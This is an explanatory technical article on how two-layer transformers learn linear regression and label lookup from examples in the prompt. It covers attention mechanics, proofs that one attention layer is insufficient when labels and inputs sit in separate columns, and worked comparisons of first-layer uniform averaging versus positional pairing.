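# How two-layer transformers learn from examples in the prompt: what each attention layer does

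## The task, the two prompt formats and how attention works

A transformer is a neural network that converts a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in small experiments, lists of numbers) into a sequence of vectors and updates those vectors in a stack of layers. Large language models are transformers. Training sets a model's weights, which then stay fixed, but the trained model can often do a new task if its prompt contains a few worked examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a language model completes with "dog".

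The example also shows why learning from the prompt is hard to study in language models. A model trained on web text has probably already stored the link between "chien" and "dog" in its weights, so it could answer without any examples, which would be in-weights learning. To separate the two kinds of learning, researchers train small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks where stored associations don't help.

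### Two tasks

In the linear regression task, each prompt has its own hidden vector θ. The prompt lists N examples, each with an input x_i, which is a list of d random numbers, and a label y_i = θ·x_i, the dot product of θ and x_i (multiply entry by entry, then add). The prompt ends with the query x_q, an input without a label, and the model must output θ·x_q. Because θ changes with every prompt, the model must use the examples to work out the answer.

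Garg and colleagues checked that memorising the vectors θ from training could not explain their 12-layer model's accuracy. Training used 32 million different θ, with d = 20. Choosing the best of these for a new prompt would still give a normalised squared error of about 0.2, whereas the model's error with 40 examples was below 0.001.

In label lookup, a simpler task, the prompt alternates items and labels and ends with a repeated item, as in "A 0 B 1 A", where the right answer is 0. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, use images of characters as items and draw the labels at random for each sequence. A may go with 0 in one prompt and 3 in the next, so in-weights learning is again useless. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, study the same task with N pairs and, in their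 simplified version, use random vectors for both items and labels.

In a lookup prompt, the query matches one item exactly, and the answer is a copy of that item's label. In regression, the query is new, and a good answer blends many labels. Both tasks require the model to connect each label with its input.

### Merged and separate prompts

A prompt enters the transformer as a matrix with one column per token. Take a regression prompt with d = 2 and θ = (2, −1). The first example has input (1, 0) and label 2, the second has input (0, 1) and label −1, and the query is (3, 1), so the correct answer is 5. There are two common ways to write this down:

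```
merged format            separate format

 1    0    3              1    0    0    0    3
 0    1    1              0    0    1    0    1
 2   -1    0              0    2    0   -1    0
```

The top two rows hold inputs and the bottom row holds labels. In general the formats look like this:

```
merged:      x_1   x_2   ...   x_N   x_q
             y_1   y_2   ...   y_N    0

separate:    x_1    0    x_2    0    ...   x_N    0    x_q
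              0    y_1    0    y_2   ...    0    y_N    0
```

A merged prompt has N + 1 columns and a separate prompt has 2N + 1. In the merged format, each input is paired with its label when the data is prepared. In the separate format, a label's column contains only the label and zeros, so it does not identify the input the label belongs to.

Ordinary text resembles the separate format. In "chat → cat" the French word and the English word occupy different columns, and the column for "cat" starts out the same whichever French word came before. Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of In-Context Learning in Shallow Transformers with Unstructured Data*, give this resemblance as their reason for leaving the merged format, which most earlier theory had assumed. They acknowledge that the separate format is only one step towards real text. Its labels are always right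 next to their inputs, and each example takes exactly two columns, while a sentence spreads its content over many. Theorists also had a practical reason to merge the columns, because with separate columns a proof must also track how labels interact with other labels and with other examples' inputs.

### One attention head, step by step

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between columns. Full-size models alternate attention layers with blocks that process each column separately, but much of the theory omits those blocks. An attention layer contains one or more heads, each with its own weight matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. A head updates h_j, the column at position j, as follows.

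1. It computes three vectors from every column: a query vector W_Q h, a key vector W_K h and a value vector W_V h. The query vector is a piece of machinery that exists at every position. It is a different thing from the query, the last input in the prompt.
2. It takes the dot product of position j's query vector with the key vector of each position i. This number is the score, and it is high when the two vectors point the same way.
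3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Equal scores become equal weights.
4. It averages the value vectors with those weights, multiplies the result by W_O, and adds it to h_j.

In one line, with m for the length of a key vector:

```
new h_j  =  h_j  +  W_O · Σ_i A_ji (W_V h_i)

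A_ji  =  softmax over i of  (W_Q h_j)·(W_K h_i) / √m
```

The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. It divides by √m because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large. When the scores are large, the softmax puts nearly all the weight on one position and has almost no slope, so training stalls.

Because of the addition in step 4, the vector at each position is the sum of the original column and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After one attention layer, a label's column can therefore hold both the label and something copied from elsewhere in the prompt. The second layer computes its key vectors from this updated column.

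### Mask, position and the attention map

Most of these models use a causal mask, which lets each position read only itself and earlier positions. The mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. During training, the model has to predict the label at every input in the prompt, not just at the query. In the separate format, each label is one column to the right of its input, so without the mask the model could copy the answer.

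Apart from the mask, attention does not depend on the order of the columns, because each score is computed only from the contents of two columns. A positional encoding is a vector specific to each position, which the model adds to the column or attaches below it so that query and key vectors reflect position as well as content. Elhage and colleagues explain how a head can then attend to a position a fixed distance away. If the encodings follow sine waves, moving one place along the sequence amounts to a rotation, and weights that apply this rotation will match each position with its predecessor whatever the tokens are. The mask also provides some positional information, since the first column can attend to only one column and the fifth can attend to five.

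An attention map is the table of weights A_ji for one head on one prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent theoretical treatment, describes each row as a probability vector over the positions that one token reads from. The row is the reader, the column is what it reads, and the mask leaves the upper right triangle empty. Two idealised first-layer maps for "A 0 B 1 A" look like this:

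```
uniform averaging                   previous-token head

     A    0    B    1    A               A   0   B   1   A
A  1.00   .    .    .    .          A    1   .   .   .   .
0  0.50 0.50   .    .    .          0    1   0   .   .   .
B  0.33 0.33 0.33   .    .          B    0   1   0   .   .
1  0.25 0.25 0.25 0.25   .          1    0   0   1   0   .
A  0.20 0.20 0.20 0.20 0.20         A    0   0   0   1   0
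```

On the left, every position attends equally to all permitted positions. On the right, every position after the first attends to the one before it, so each label (second and fourth rows) attends to its own item. Combining labels with their own items in the first layer can be called pairing, and a previous-token head is one way to do it.

The last row of a second-layer attention map is the relevant one for this task, because it shows the fifth position's attention weights. Singh and colleagues take the weight on the second position, which holds the correct label, and subtract the weight on the fourth, which holds the wrong one. A head that attends uniformly scores 0, and one that puts all its weight on the correct label scores 1.

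An attention map shows only where a head reads from, which is determined by W_Q and W_K. Elhage and colleagues stress that this is separable from what information the head moves, which is determined by W_V and W_O. A bright cell in the map also does not prove that the model's output depends on it.

### What one layer can do with merged columns

With a merged prompt, a single attention layer is enough for a reasonable prediction. The calculation is easiest with linear attention, a simplified form that skips the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, write out suitable weights. W_Q and W_K keep the input part of a column and erase the label. W_V does the reverse: it erases the input and keeps the label, multiplied by a constant η. At the query, then:

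```
score of example i    =  x_i · x_q
value of example i    =  η y_i
prediction            ŷ  =  η Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_q)
```

The sum weights each label in proportion to how closely its input aligns with the query. The query's own column adds nothing, since its label entry is 0. For the small prompt above and η = 1, the sum is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5, which is correct.

The prediction is exactly right only because the two inputs are perpendicular and have length one. If the second example is instead input (1, 1) with label 1, and the query is (0, 1), the rule predicts 1, but the correct label is −1. With many random inputs, these errors average out. Substituting y_i = θ·x_i turns the prediction into η θᵀ(Σ x_i x_iᵀ) x_q. For N independent inputs with unit variance, the sum is close to N times the identity, so setting η near 1/N gives roughly θ·x_q. The approximation improves as N grows relative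 to d.

The same formula follows from one step of gradient descent, which improves a model's weights by small steps that reduce its error. Suppose we fit a linear model w·x to the examples by minimising L(w) = ½ Σ (w·x_i − y_i)². The gradient is Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i. At w = 0 this equals −Σ y_i x_i, so one step with step size η gives w = η Σ y_i x_i, and the prediction w·x_q equals the ŷ above. The transformer gets the same prediction by summing labels weighted by similarity, without changing its own weights or computing w explicitly.

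von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, had found the equivalence earlier and asked whether training arrives at it. They trained single linear attention layers on merged prompts and compared them with one gradient step on 10,000 fresh tasks. The predictions agreed closely, and after a correction for scale the trained weights matched the constructed ones. Mahankali and colleagues then proved that, for inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, no other weights for such a layer achieve a lower expected error.

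Real transformers keep the softmax, but two softmax heads can still closely approximate the linear rule. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports on one-layer softmax models trained on merged prompts with d = 5 and N = 40. Each head computed an average of the labels with weights proportional to exp(ω x_i·x_q). In the two-head model, training gave ω ≈ 0.13 in one head and ω ≈ −0.13 in the other, and their outputs entered the prediction with opposite signs. For small ω, exp(ωz) is about 1 + ωz, so the constant parts cancel in the difference, leaving the linear rule with a small correction that subtracts the average score. This model's error closely tracked that of the gradient-descent rule, while a single softmax head had a higher error.

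The rule is still not a strong regression method because it doesn't correct for overlaps between inputs. Least squares does, but it requires inverting a matrix, which one linear layer cannot do. Garg and colleagues used the average of y_i x_i as one of their simple baselines, and their 12-layer model beat it by a wide margin.

### The two-layer claim

With the same weights, the prediction in the separate format is 0 whatever the examples are. The columns that hold inputs get useful scores but have label entries of 0, while the columns that hold labels get scores of 0 because they have no input part, so every term is 0. The next section discusses proofs of how far this failure extends to other choices of weights.

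With two layers, the first can copy x_i into the column of y_i. That column then holds both x_i and y_i, as in the merged format, so the second layer can run the rule just described. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the first layer does this copying and the second performs one step of gradient descent. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes a similar process for label lookup, in which the first layer puts each item and its label into a single column, and a head known as an induction head in the second layer matches the repeated item and copies its label.

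Xing and colleagues make the most general version of the claim. From the attention maps of a two-layer model trained on separate regression prompts, they infer that the first layer "aggregates different columns" and the second learns from the examples and makes the prediction. "Aggregates" covers two different operations. Without positional encoding, the weights along each row of the first-layer map are almost equal, so the layer averages uniformly. With positional encoding, they describe the first layer as pairing each label with its own input. Pairing clearly gives the second layer what it needs. It is much less obvious that uniform averaging does, because it mixes every label with the inputs of other examples as well as its own.

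## Proofs that one attention layer is not enough

Take the small regression prompt from the previous section, in the separate format, and swap its two labels:

```
original                   labels swapped

 1    0    0    0    3      1    0    0    0    3
 0    0    1    0    1      0    0    1    0    1
 0    2    0   -1    0      0   -1    0    2    0
```

The correct answer is 5 for the left prompt, where θ is (2, −1), and −1 for the right prompt, where θ is (−1, 2). But the two prompts contain the same five columns in a different order. Without positional encoding, a single layer's output at the query doesn't depend on that order, because the causal mask lets the last column attend to every column. The layer therefore makes the same prediction for both prompts, and at least one prediction is wrong, whatever the model's weights are.

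The example rules out a perfect one-layer model, but it doesn't show how large the error has to be.

### Regression: the same answer for θ and −θ

Xing and colleagues answer that question in their Theorem 1. They consider one softmax layer and combine W_Q and W_K into a single matrix, made up of a d × d block A, a row b of d numbers, and a last column of zeros. The scores at the query are then:

```
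input column (x_i, 0):    x_iᵀ A x_q
label column (0, y_i):    y_i (b·x_q)
```

The input columns still have label entries of 0, so only the label columns add to the numerator of the prediction:

```
                        Σ y_i exp(y_i b·x_q)
ŷ  =  ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
      Σ exp(x_iᵀ A x_q)  +  exp(x_qᵀ A x_q)  +  Σ exp(y_i b·x_q)
```

The example inputs appear only in the denominator, which is the same for every label.

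Now keep θ fixed and let the number of examples N grow, so that each sum approaches N times its expected value. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, so each label is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance |θ|². The numerator becomes:

```
Σ y_i exp(y_i b·x_q)  ≈  N |θ|² (b·x_q) exp( ½ |θ|² (b·x_q)² )
```

(The printed proof omits the square on the last factor, which doesn't affect the argument.) The denominator also depends on θ only through its length |θ|. Since θ and −θ have the same length, the model makes the same prediction for both, while the correct answer θ·x_q changes sign.

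The two vectors are equally likely. If the model predicts g and the correct answers are t and −t, its average squared error is

```
½ (g − t)²  +  ½ (g + t)²  =  g² + t²
```

which is smallest at g = 0. The best one-layer model therefore ignores the examples and answers approximately 0. Its remaining error is the average of (θ·x_q)², which equals 1 in this setup because each entry of θ has variance 1/d. The theorem itself gives only the order of magnitude: the error stays constant as N grows.

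The column of zeros in the key-query matrix is not a serious restriction, because it multiplies the query's label entry, which is already 0. Extra heads don't help, because if each head's output is the same for θ and −θ, so is their sum. The theorem's bounds on the size of A and b are more important, since the sums might not settle near their averages if the scores could grow without limit.

The limit of many examples also matters because a layer can do slightly better than 0 with a single example. If A gives low scores to inputs that resemble the query, the denominator shrinks when x_1 is similar to x_q, which gives y_1 more weight. With many examples, the shared denominator raises or lowers all the labels together, so this advantage disappears.

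Theorem 1 assumes no positional encoding, but Xing and colleagues extend the result to models with positional encoding in their Proposition 1. The encoding can make a label's score depend on its position, but the label's column still contains no information about x_i. Without the causal mask, a model with positional encoding copies the answers during training, so its training loss is close to zero. At test time the answers are missing, and the error is again of constant order.

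### Label lookup: a bound on size

In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) give a proof for label lookup that makes far weaker assumptions about the model. They allow any positional encoding, any functions for computing the query, key and value vectors, and any function for turning the final column into an answer, and work out how large the layer has to be.

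In their version of the task, the model outputs the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. They measure size as the product hmp, where h is the number of heads, m is the length of the vectors and p is the number of bits in each number. A one-layer model that is right on every prompt of n tokens, even with only three different symbols, must satisfy

```
hmp  ≥  (n − 1) / 2C
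```

for some constant C. A prompt with N pairs has 2N + 1 tokens, so the right-hand side is N/C.

The proof uses a puzzle in which Alice has a string of N bits and Bob has a number i between 1 and N. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob must then name her i-th bit. Because Alice doesn't know i, she has to send at least N bits. If her messages were shorter, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them at any position where they differ.

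Alice and Bob can turn this puzzle into a lookup prompt. Alice's bits are the labels. Bob writes the items, with a question mark at the i-th place and 0 everywhere else, and the prompt ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1011 and Bob has i = 3, the prompt is:

```
item  label  item  label  item  label  item  label  query
 0      1     0      0     ?      1     0      1      ?
```

The correct output is the label after the first question mark, which is Alice's third bit.

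At the last position, each head takes a weighted average over all the columns. The score of a label column depends only on the final question mark, the label and its position, not on where Bob put his first question mark, so Alice can compute her share of the average on her own. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of her value vectors and the logarithm of her total weight, each rounded to about 3p bits. Bob adds the contribution of his own columns, runs the rest of the model and reads off the answer. Alice's message takes C·hmp bits and must contain at least N bits, which gives the bound hmp ≥ N/C.

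This argument does not work for a second attention layer, because the first layer may have copied Bob's items into Alice's label columns. Alice then cannot compute her share without information from Bob.

Two layers are enough with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length and numbers whose bit count grows only like log n. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), a follow-up on Markov chains, covers longer patterns, in which the last k tokens must match. The size required of one layer is linear in the sequence length n, which is exponentially larger than log n. Later papers sometimes misstate this gap, as *Momentum Attention* (2026) does when it describes the theorem as requiring width exponential in n.

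The bound is weak for short prompts. A layer with one head, vectors of length 64 and 32-bit numbers has hmp = 2,048. The rounding in the proof makes C at least 3, so the theorem rules out this layer only for prompts with more than 6,000 pairs. Extra capacity doesn't seem to help trained models, though. In *HiPPO Zoo* (2026), one-layer transformers with 27,000 parameters scored about 33% on a lookup task, and those with ten times as many scored about 32%.

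### What a very large single layer could do

A large enough layer can copy the whole prompt into the last column. Suppose the vectors have at least n entries, and the value vector at position i holds its token in entry i and zeros elsewhere. Uniform attention then writes every token, divided by n, into the last column. The function that produces the final answer can do the lookup from that column, including all the comparing, so attention only has to gather the tokens.

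High precision can replace long vectors. Kozachinskiy (2024) points out in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* that a softmax layer with unlimited precision can encode the entire input as a string of digits, and a large enough network after it can compute any function from those digits. On some tasks even a small network is enough. For example, to check whether a string of n bits is a palindrome, one layer can compute a number that is zero exactly when the two halves mirror each other, using vectors of constant length but numbers with about n bits.

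Lookup doesn't have such a shortcut. Kozachinskiy first proved this for a related task, function composition, where the prompt lists φ(1), φ(2), ..., φ(n) and the model must find φ(φ(1)). Even with infinite precision, either the vector length or the size of the final network must grow as some power of n. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) then found a general criterion in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*. They divide the positions of the prompt into two groups and count how many settings of the first group can receive every possible pattern of yes/no answers as the second group varies. If that count is large, a single layer needs long vectors, many heads or a large final network.

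Their examples don't include label lookup, but the prompts Alice and Bob build meet the criterion. Bob can put his question mark in any of N places, and Alice can produce any pattern of answers across those places by choosing matching bits. So the count is at least N, and better precision alone cannot make a small single layer sufficient.

### Ways round the proofs

Both impossibility arguments depend on the label's column containing no information about its item when the layer computes its attention scores. Muşat and colleagues likewise argue that two layers are needed because the label and the repeated item initially have no information in common.

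Putting each input and its label in the same column removes the obstacle, which is why the one-layer regression rule in the previous section works. So the prompt format is the first thing to check in any positive result about one-layer models. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (Wu and Cao, 2026) puts each input, its label and a position marker in the same column. One layer can then copy the label of the nearest example, because a sharp softmax places nearly all its weight on the closest input.

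Wu and Cao's harder task is to output the majority label among the K nearest examples. They prove that for odd K between 3 and N − 2, every one-layer model that answers directly is wrong on some prompt, even if the distances are clearly distinct. One layer can do the task if it first writes K − 1 intermediate columns. At each step it selects one neighbour, adds its label to a running total and records its position so that the next step can skip it. This shows that one layer can select several neighbours, but not that it can connect inputs and labels in separate columns, because each input in these prompts already shares a column with its label.

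Another way round keeps the columns separate but computes each key vector from the previous token:

```
position       1    2    3    4    5
token          A    0    B    1    A
key from       -    A    0    B    1
value from     A    0    B    1    A
```

The final A matches the key at position 2, where the value is 0, the correct label. In the puzzle, the keys at Alice's positions now come from Bob's items, so she cannot compute her share alone.

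Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer*, prove that one layer with this delay solves the lookup task. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, make the delay learnable, with four extra numbers per head that set how much of the current and previous tokens goes into each key and value. One such layer can represent their idealised induction head exactly, and in a small training experiment it learned the task faster than two ordinary layers. Pairing is built into the architecture of these models, so attention doesn't have to do it.

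Ordinary attention computes each score from two columns, whereas the Strassen attention of Kozachinskiy and colleagues uses three. They prove that one layer of Strassen attention, with constant size, can solve function composition. It requires more computation than ordinary attention, with a running time that grows faster than the square of the prompt length but more slowly than its cube.

A model can also run the same layer more than once. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, tested this on chained lookup, where each answer becomes the next item to look up. With sequences of 256 letters from a four-letter alphabet and chains of 16 lookups, a single layer reached 48.9% accuracy in one pass and 99.9% in six, the same accuracy as a model with six different layers. They also prove that ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 passes are enough for a chain of p lookups. Two passes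 are therefore enough for a single lookup, so the second round of attention doesn't need its own weights.

Writing out intermediate steps has a similar effect. To find φ(φ(1)), a model can write φ(1) into the prompt and then use it to find the second value. *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (2025) gives a construction with one layer, one head and vectors of length six that applies φ t times in t steps. The construction uses hard attention, in which each position reads only the column with the highest score.

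A second layer is therefore one solution among several. The proofs show that a small model with ordinary attention and separate columns cannot combine each label with its input and compare that input with the query in a single round, so it has to do the combining first. They don't show how a two-layer model should combine the columns. To tell apart the two prompts at the start of this section, the first layer only has to pass different columns to the second layer for each prompt. With a causal mask, even uniform averaging does that, because the column of the first label then mixes (1, 0) with 2 in one prompt and with −1 in the other.

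## Hand-set weights for regression

We can test whether uniform averaging gives the second layer enough information by choosing the weights of both layers by hand and calculating the prediction. This can show that some setting of the weights works, but not that training finds it. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) includes this caveat for the one-layer regression rule.

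Xing and colleagues give hand-set weights both for uniform averaging (their Theorem 2) and for pairing (Theorems 3 to 6).

### An example with three pairs

In an example with d = 1 and θ = 2, the inputs are 1, −1 and 2, the labels are 2, −2 and 4, and the query x_q is 1, so the correct answer is 2. The second layer uses the linear rule from the first section. Since x_q = 1, its prediction is a constant η times the sum of input entry × label entry over all columns.

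On the raw columns this sum is again 0. Uniform averaging adds to each column the mean of all columns up to and including itself:

```
raw columns
input      1      0     -1      0      2      0      1
label      0      2      0     -2      0      4      0
product    0      0      0      0      0      0      0     sum  0

after uniform averaging
input    2.00   0.50  -1.00   0.00   2.40   0.33   1.43
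label    0.00   3.00   0.67  -2.00   0.00   4.67   0.57
product  0.00   1.50  -0.67   0.00   0.00   1.56   0.82   sum  3.21
```

If θ were −2, all the labels would change sign and the sum would be −3.21. The second layer can therefore distinguish θ from −θ, which a single layer cannot do in a long prompt.

With perfect pairing, the second layer would instead receive the columns (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (2, 4). The products are 2, 2 and 8, which add up to 12. Dividing by the sum of the squared inputs, 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, gives exactly 2. This division always recovers θ when d = 1, because y_i = θx_i and so Σ x_i y_i = θ Σ x_i².

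The 3.21 combines about 4.5 from products of a label with its own input and about −1.3 from products of a label with some other input. Uniform averaging is useful only if the first contribution outgrows the second as the prompt gets longer.

### Where the weight 1/i comes from

In Theorem 2, the first layer's key-query weights are all zero. Every score is then zero, so the softmax gives equal weight to every column the causal mask permits. The value matrix is the identity, and the residual stream keeps the original column. The first four columns become:

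```
column 1 (x_1)     input  2 x_1                    label  0
column 2 (y_1)     input  1/2 x_1                  label  3/2 y_1
column 3 (x_2)     input  1/3 x_1 + 4/3 x_2        label  1/3 y_1
column 4 (y_2)     input  1/4 x_1 + 1/4 x_2        label  1/4 y_1 + 5/4 y_2
```

The second layer multiplies the two parts of each column, so y_i meets its own x_i in several places. The first is column 2i, where the label arrives. That column holds y_i at slightly more than full strength and x_i at strength 1/(2i), which gives a product of about 1/(2i). Every later column k holds both at strength 1/k and contributes 1/k². Adding everything up:

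```
from y_i itself in column 2i          1/(2i)
from the means in columns 2i onward   Σ 1/k²  ≈  1/(2i) − 1/(2N)
                                      ─────────────────────────
weight of example i                   1/i − 1/(2N)
```

The first example has a weight of about 1, the second about 1/2 and the tenth about 1/10. The sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N is the harmonic series, which is close to log N + 0.58 (with natural logarithms). The N subtractions of 1/(2N) remove 0.5, so the weights add up to about log N. Xing and colleagues accordingly set the second layer's constant to 1/log N, and the prediction is

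```
ŷ  ≈  (1/log N) · x_qᵀ [ Σ (1/i − 1/(2N)) x_i x_iᵀ ] θ  +  cross terms / log N
```

Each x_i x_iᵀ equals the identity matrix on average, so the first part is approximately θ·x_q.

### The cross terms

The cross terms, which are products of a label y_i with another example's input x_j, also have substantial weights. A label and an input first share a column when the later of the two appears, so the weight is about 1/m, where m is the larger of i and j. Uniform averaging therefore gives y_2 x_1 nearly the same weight as y_2 x_2.

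The cross terms, however, have random signs. Each product y_i (x_j·x_q) has mean zero and mean square d. There are about 2m such pairs for each m, so their squared weights sum to roughly Σ 2m/m² = 2 log N, and the variance of the sum of cross terms is about 2d log N. (The printed proof uses somewhat different weights and a looser bound, 12d log N, which grows at the same rate.) This sum therefore typically has size √(2d log N), while the useful part grows like log N. Dividing by log N leaves an error of order √(d/log N), as the theorem states.

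This error goes to zero extremely slowly. To halve it, log N must quadruple, so a prompt with 30 examples would need 810,000.

### Why the mask is necessary

Without the causal mask, the first layer would add the same mean to every column. The raw columns contribute nothing to the sum of products, and what remains, ignoring the query's small share, is

```
3 (Σ x_i)(Σ y_i) / (2N + 1)
```

Because the labels are linear in the inputs, Σ y_i = θ·Σ x_i. The two totals therefore form one valid example of the same regression task, with an input vector of large norm. The second layer gets no more information from the whole prompt than it would from that single example, so adding examples to the prompt doesn't help.

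With the mask, each column has its own running mean. The running means after one, two and three examples are themselves different examples of the same task, so they give the second layer information about θ in different directions. The model can learn even when the attention weights within each row of the attention map are equal, because the rows have different lengths. Xing and colleagues describe the requirement as mixing the columns asymmetrically across examples.

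### How many examples the average is worth

The weights 1/i make the order of the examples matter. In a prompt with 30 examples, the first one holds a quarter of the total weight and the first three hold 46%. Statisticians measure this kind of loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give an average with the same variance:

```
effective sample size  =  (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

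N = 30       3.99² / 1.61   ≈  10
N = 1,000    7.49² / 1.64   ≈  34
```

This illustrative calculation for w_i = 1/i leaves out the cross terms, so it underestimates the number of examples needed. Even so, an effective size of 100 would require about 200,000 examples.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) discusses the formula in importance sampling, where it only approximates a ratio of variances. Here it is exact because the terms being averaged are independent and have equal variance. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) also interprets the effective sample size as the average number of random pairs of examples needed to get one that contains the same example twice. Each example in a pair is drawn with probability proportional to its weight.

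### Training has to set the scale

In the three-example prompt, uniform averaging gave 3.21 and pairing gave 12, while the answer was 2. The constant η has to scale these outputs toward the answer. Like every other weight, it is the same for all prompts, so it cannot depend on the inputs in a particular prompt. Theorem 2's constant, 1/log 3, reduces 3.21 to 2.92. After pairing, 1/N reduces 12 to 4, which is still too high because these three inputs are larger than typical draws from a standard Gaussian.

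Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, work out which scale training selects for one linear attention layer on merged prompts. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and prove that it reaches the lowest possible error from a suitable starting point. For standard Gaussian inputs, and for test prompts as long as the training prompts, the resulting prediction is

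```
ŷ  =  Σ y_i (x_i·x_q) / (N + d + 1)
```

In the example, this is 12/5 = 2.4. The denominator is larger than N because the sum varies from prompt to prompt, and slightly shrinking a noisy prediction reduces its average squared error.

A fixed scale can make predictions too small or too large. Zhang and colleagues divide the sum by the length of the test prompt, but the remaining factor, 1/(1 + (d+1)/N), still depends on the length N of the training prompts. A model trained with d = 5 and N = 30 therefore makes predictions that are too small by a sixth, however many examples it gets later. The error is larger if the inputs change. Doubling their variance at test time doubles the sum, which makes the predictions about twice as large as they should be.

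In several dimensions, dividing by the actual inputs, as in 12/6, means inverting a matrix. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) prove in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that a stack of linear attention layers can approximate this inverse, with an error that shrinks as the stack gets deeper. A single second layer can only apply an average correction.

### Pairing with a shared positional code

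Pairing avoids most of the cross terms. For this, Xing and colleagues use a positional encoding that is identical for the two columns of an example and perpendicular to the encodings of all other examples:

```
added to x_1 and y_1:    s · (1, 0, 0, ...)
added to x_2 and y_2:    s · (0, 1, 0, ...)
added to x_3 and y_3:    s · (0, 0, 1, ...)
```

The number s is the length of the code. The first layer's key-query weights multiply the input parts of two columns and scale the result by a number g. A label's column has no input of its own, so its input part consists only of the code. The scores at the column of y_i are therefore:

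```
own input x_i          g s²  +  g s · (entry i of x_i)
own label y_i          g s²
earlier input x_j      g s · (entry i of x_j)
earlier label y_j      0
```

Suppose that g s² is large and g s is small. The random entries then hardly matter, and the column divides nearly all its attention equally between its own input and itself. Writing a for g s², the strength of the pairing, each of these two columns gets a weight of about

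```
e^a / ( 2 e^a + 2(i − 1) )
```

For the 30th example, this weight is 0.02 at a = 0, 0.20 at a = 3, 0.42 at a = 5 and 0.499 at a = 10. At a = 0 the first layer averages uniformly, so increasing a moves it gradually from one strategy to the other. Strong pairing requires a to be well above log N, because otherwise the many small weights on other columns add up.

According to Theorem 3, this half-and-half division holds for all examples at once when d is large. The scalings printed in the theorem don't quite achieve this, because they make g s grow like log d, so the random entry of x_i can shift the division strongly towards the input or the label. A longer code and a smaller g fix the problem. With s = 100 and g = 0.001, for example, a is 10 and g s is only 0.1. However, these changes leave a larger residue of the code in the second layer.

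After the first layer, with the value matrix again set to the identity, the column of y_i contains ½x_i, 1½y_i and twice the code. The product of the input and label entries is now ¾x_i y_i, so the sum in the small example would be 9 instead of 12. The scale can absorb the factor of ¾ because it is the same for every example. The columns that hold inputs attend almost entirely to themselves because the mask hides their labels, so their label entries stay zero.

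### More examples than dimensions

This code would not work for the three-example prompt, whose inputs have only one entry, because three perpendicular codes need three dimensions. In general, N perpendicular codes need N dimensions, so Theorem 3 requires N < d. But no method can determine θ from fewer examples than unknowns. Even with perfect pairing, the best linear rule would have more than half the error of a model that always answers 0.

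Theorem 4 covers the case where N is much larger than the available dimensions. Some codes then have to point in similar directions, so a label's column collects inputs from other examples along with its own. How large N must be before this ruins the pairing depends on the code. If the codes are very short, they barely affect the scores, and the fluctuations in the other inputs hide x_i. In the most favourable case in the proof, where the codes are long and g is small, the fluctuations hide x_i only once N is far larger than e^d.

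The proof assumes codes no longer than √d. Without this limit, two dimensions would be enough, because the codes could be spaced evenly around a circle. For 30 examples, neighbouring codes would be 12 degrees apart, and g s² would have to be about 460 to separate their scores by 10. The number of dimensions therefore limits pairing only when the codes are of moderate length.

In practice, a transformer first uses an embedding matrix to turn each column of d + 1 numbers into a vector of p numbers, and p can be much larger than d. Theorem 5 shows that pairing then works for N < p. The label's column again contains its own input and label plus a known amount of code, which is the merged format with a positional residue. Xing and colleagues use p = 64 in their main experiments with d = 5 and N = 30, so every example can have its own perpendicular code.

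### The error after pairing

Theorem 6 starts from these paired columns and adds one linear attention layer, which gives a squared error of order d/N. Apart from the code's residue, the prediction is the same as for one layer on merged columns. With standard Gaussian inputs, its average squared error is (d + 1)/N at a scale of 1/N, and (d + 1)/(N + d + 1) at the slightly smaller scale that results from training.

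The second layer also multiplies codes with inputs and labels, which produces extra terms alongside the main sum. Xing and colleagues prove that most of these products are small compared with the main sum. They also choose the embedding so that the query's own code does not affect the entry that holds the prediction.

The difference between the two strategies is large. For d = 5, calculating the expected squared error directly from the hand-set weights, this time with the cross terms, gives approximately:

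| Examples N | Averaging, scale 1/log N | Averaging, best scale | Pairing, best scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.006 |

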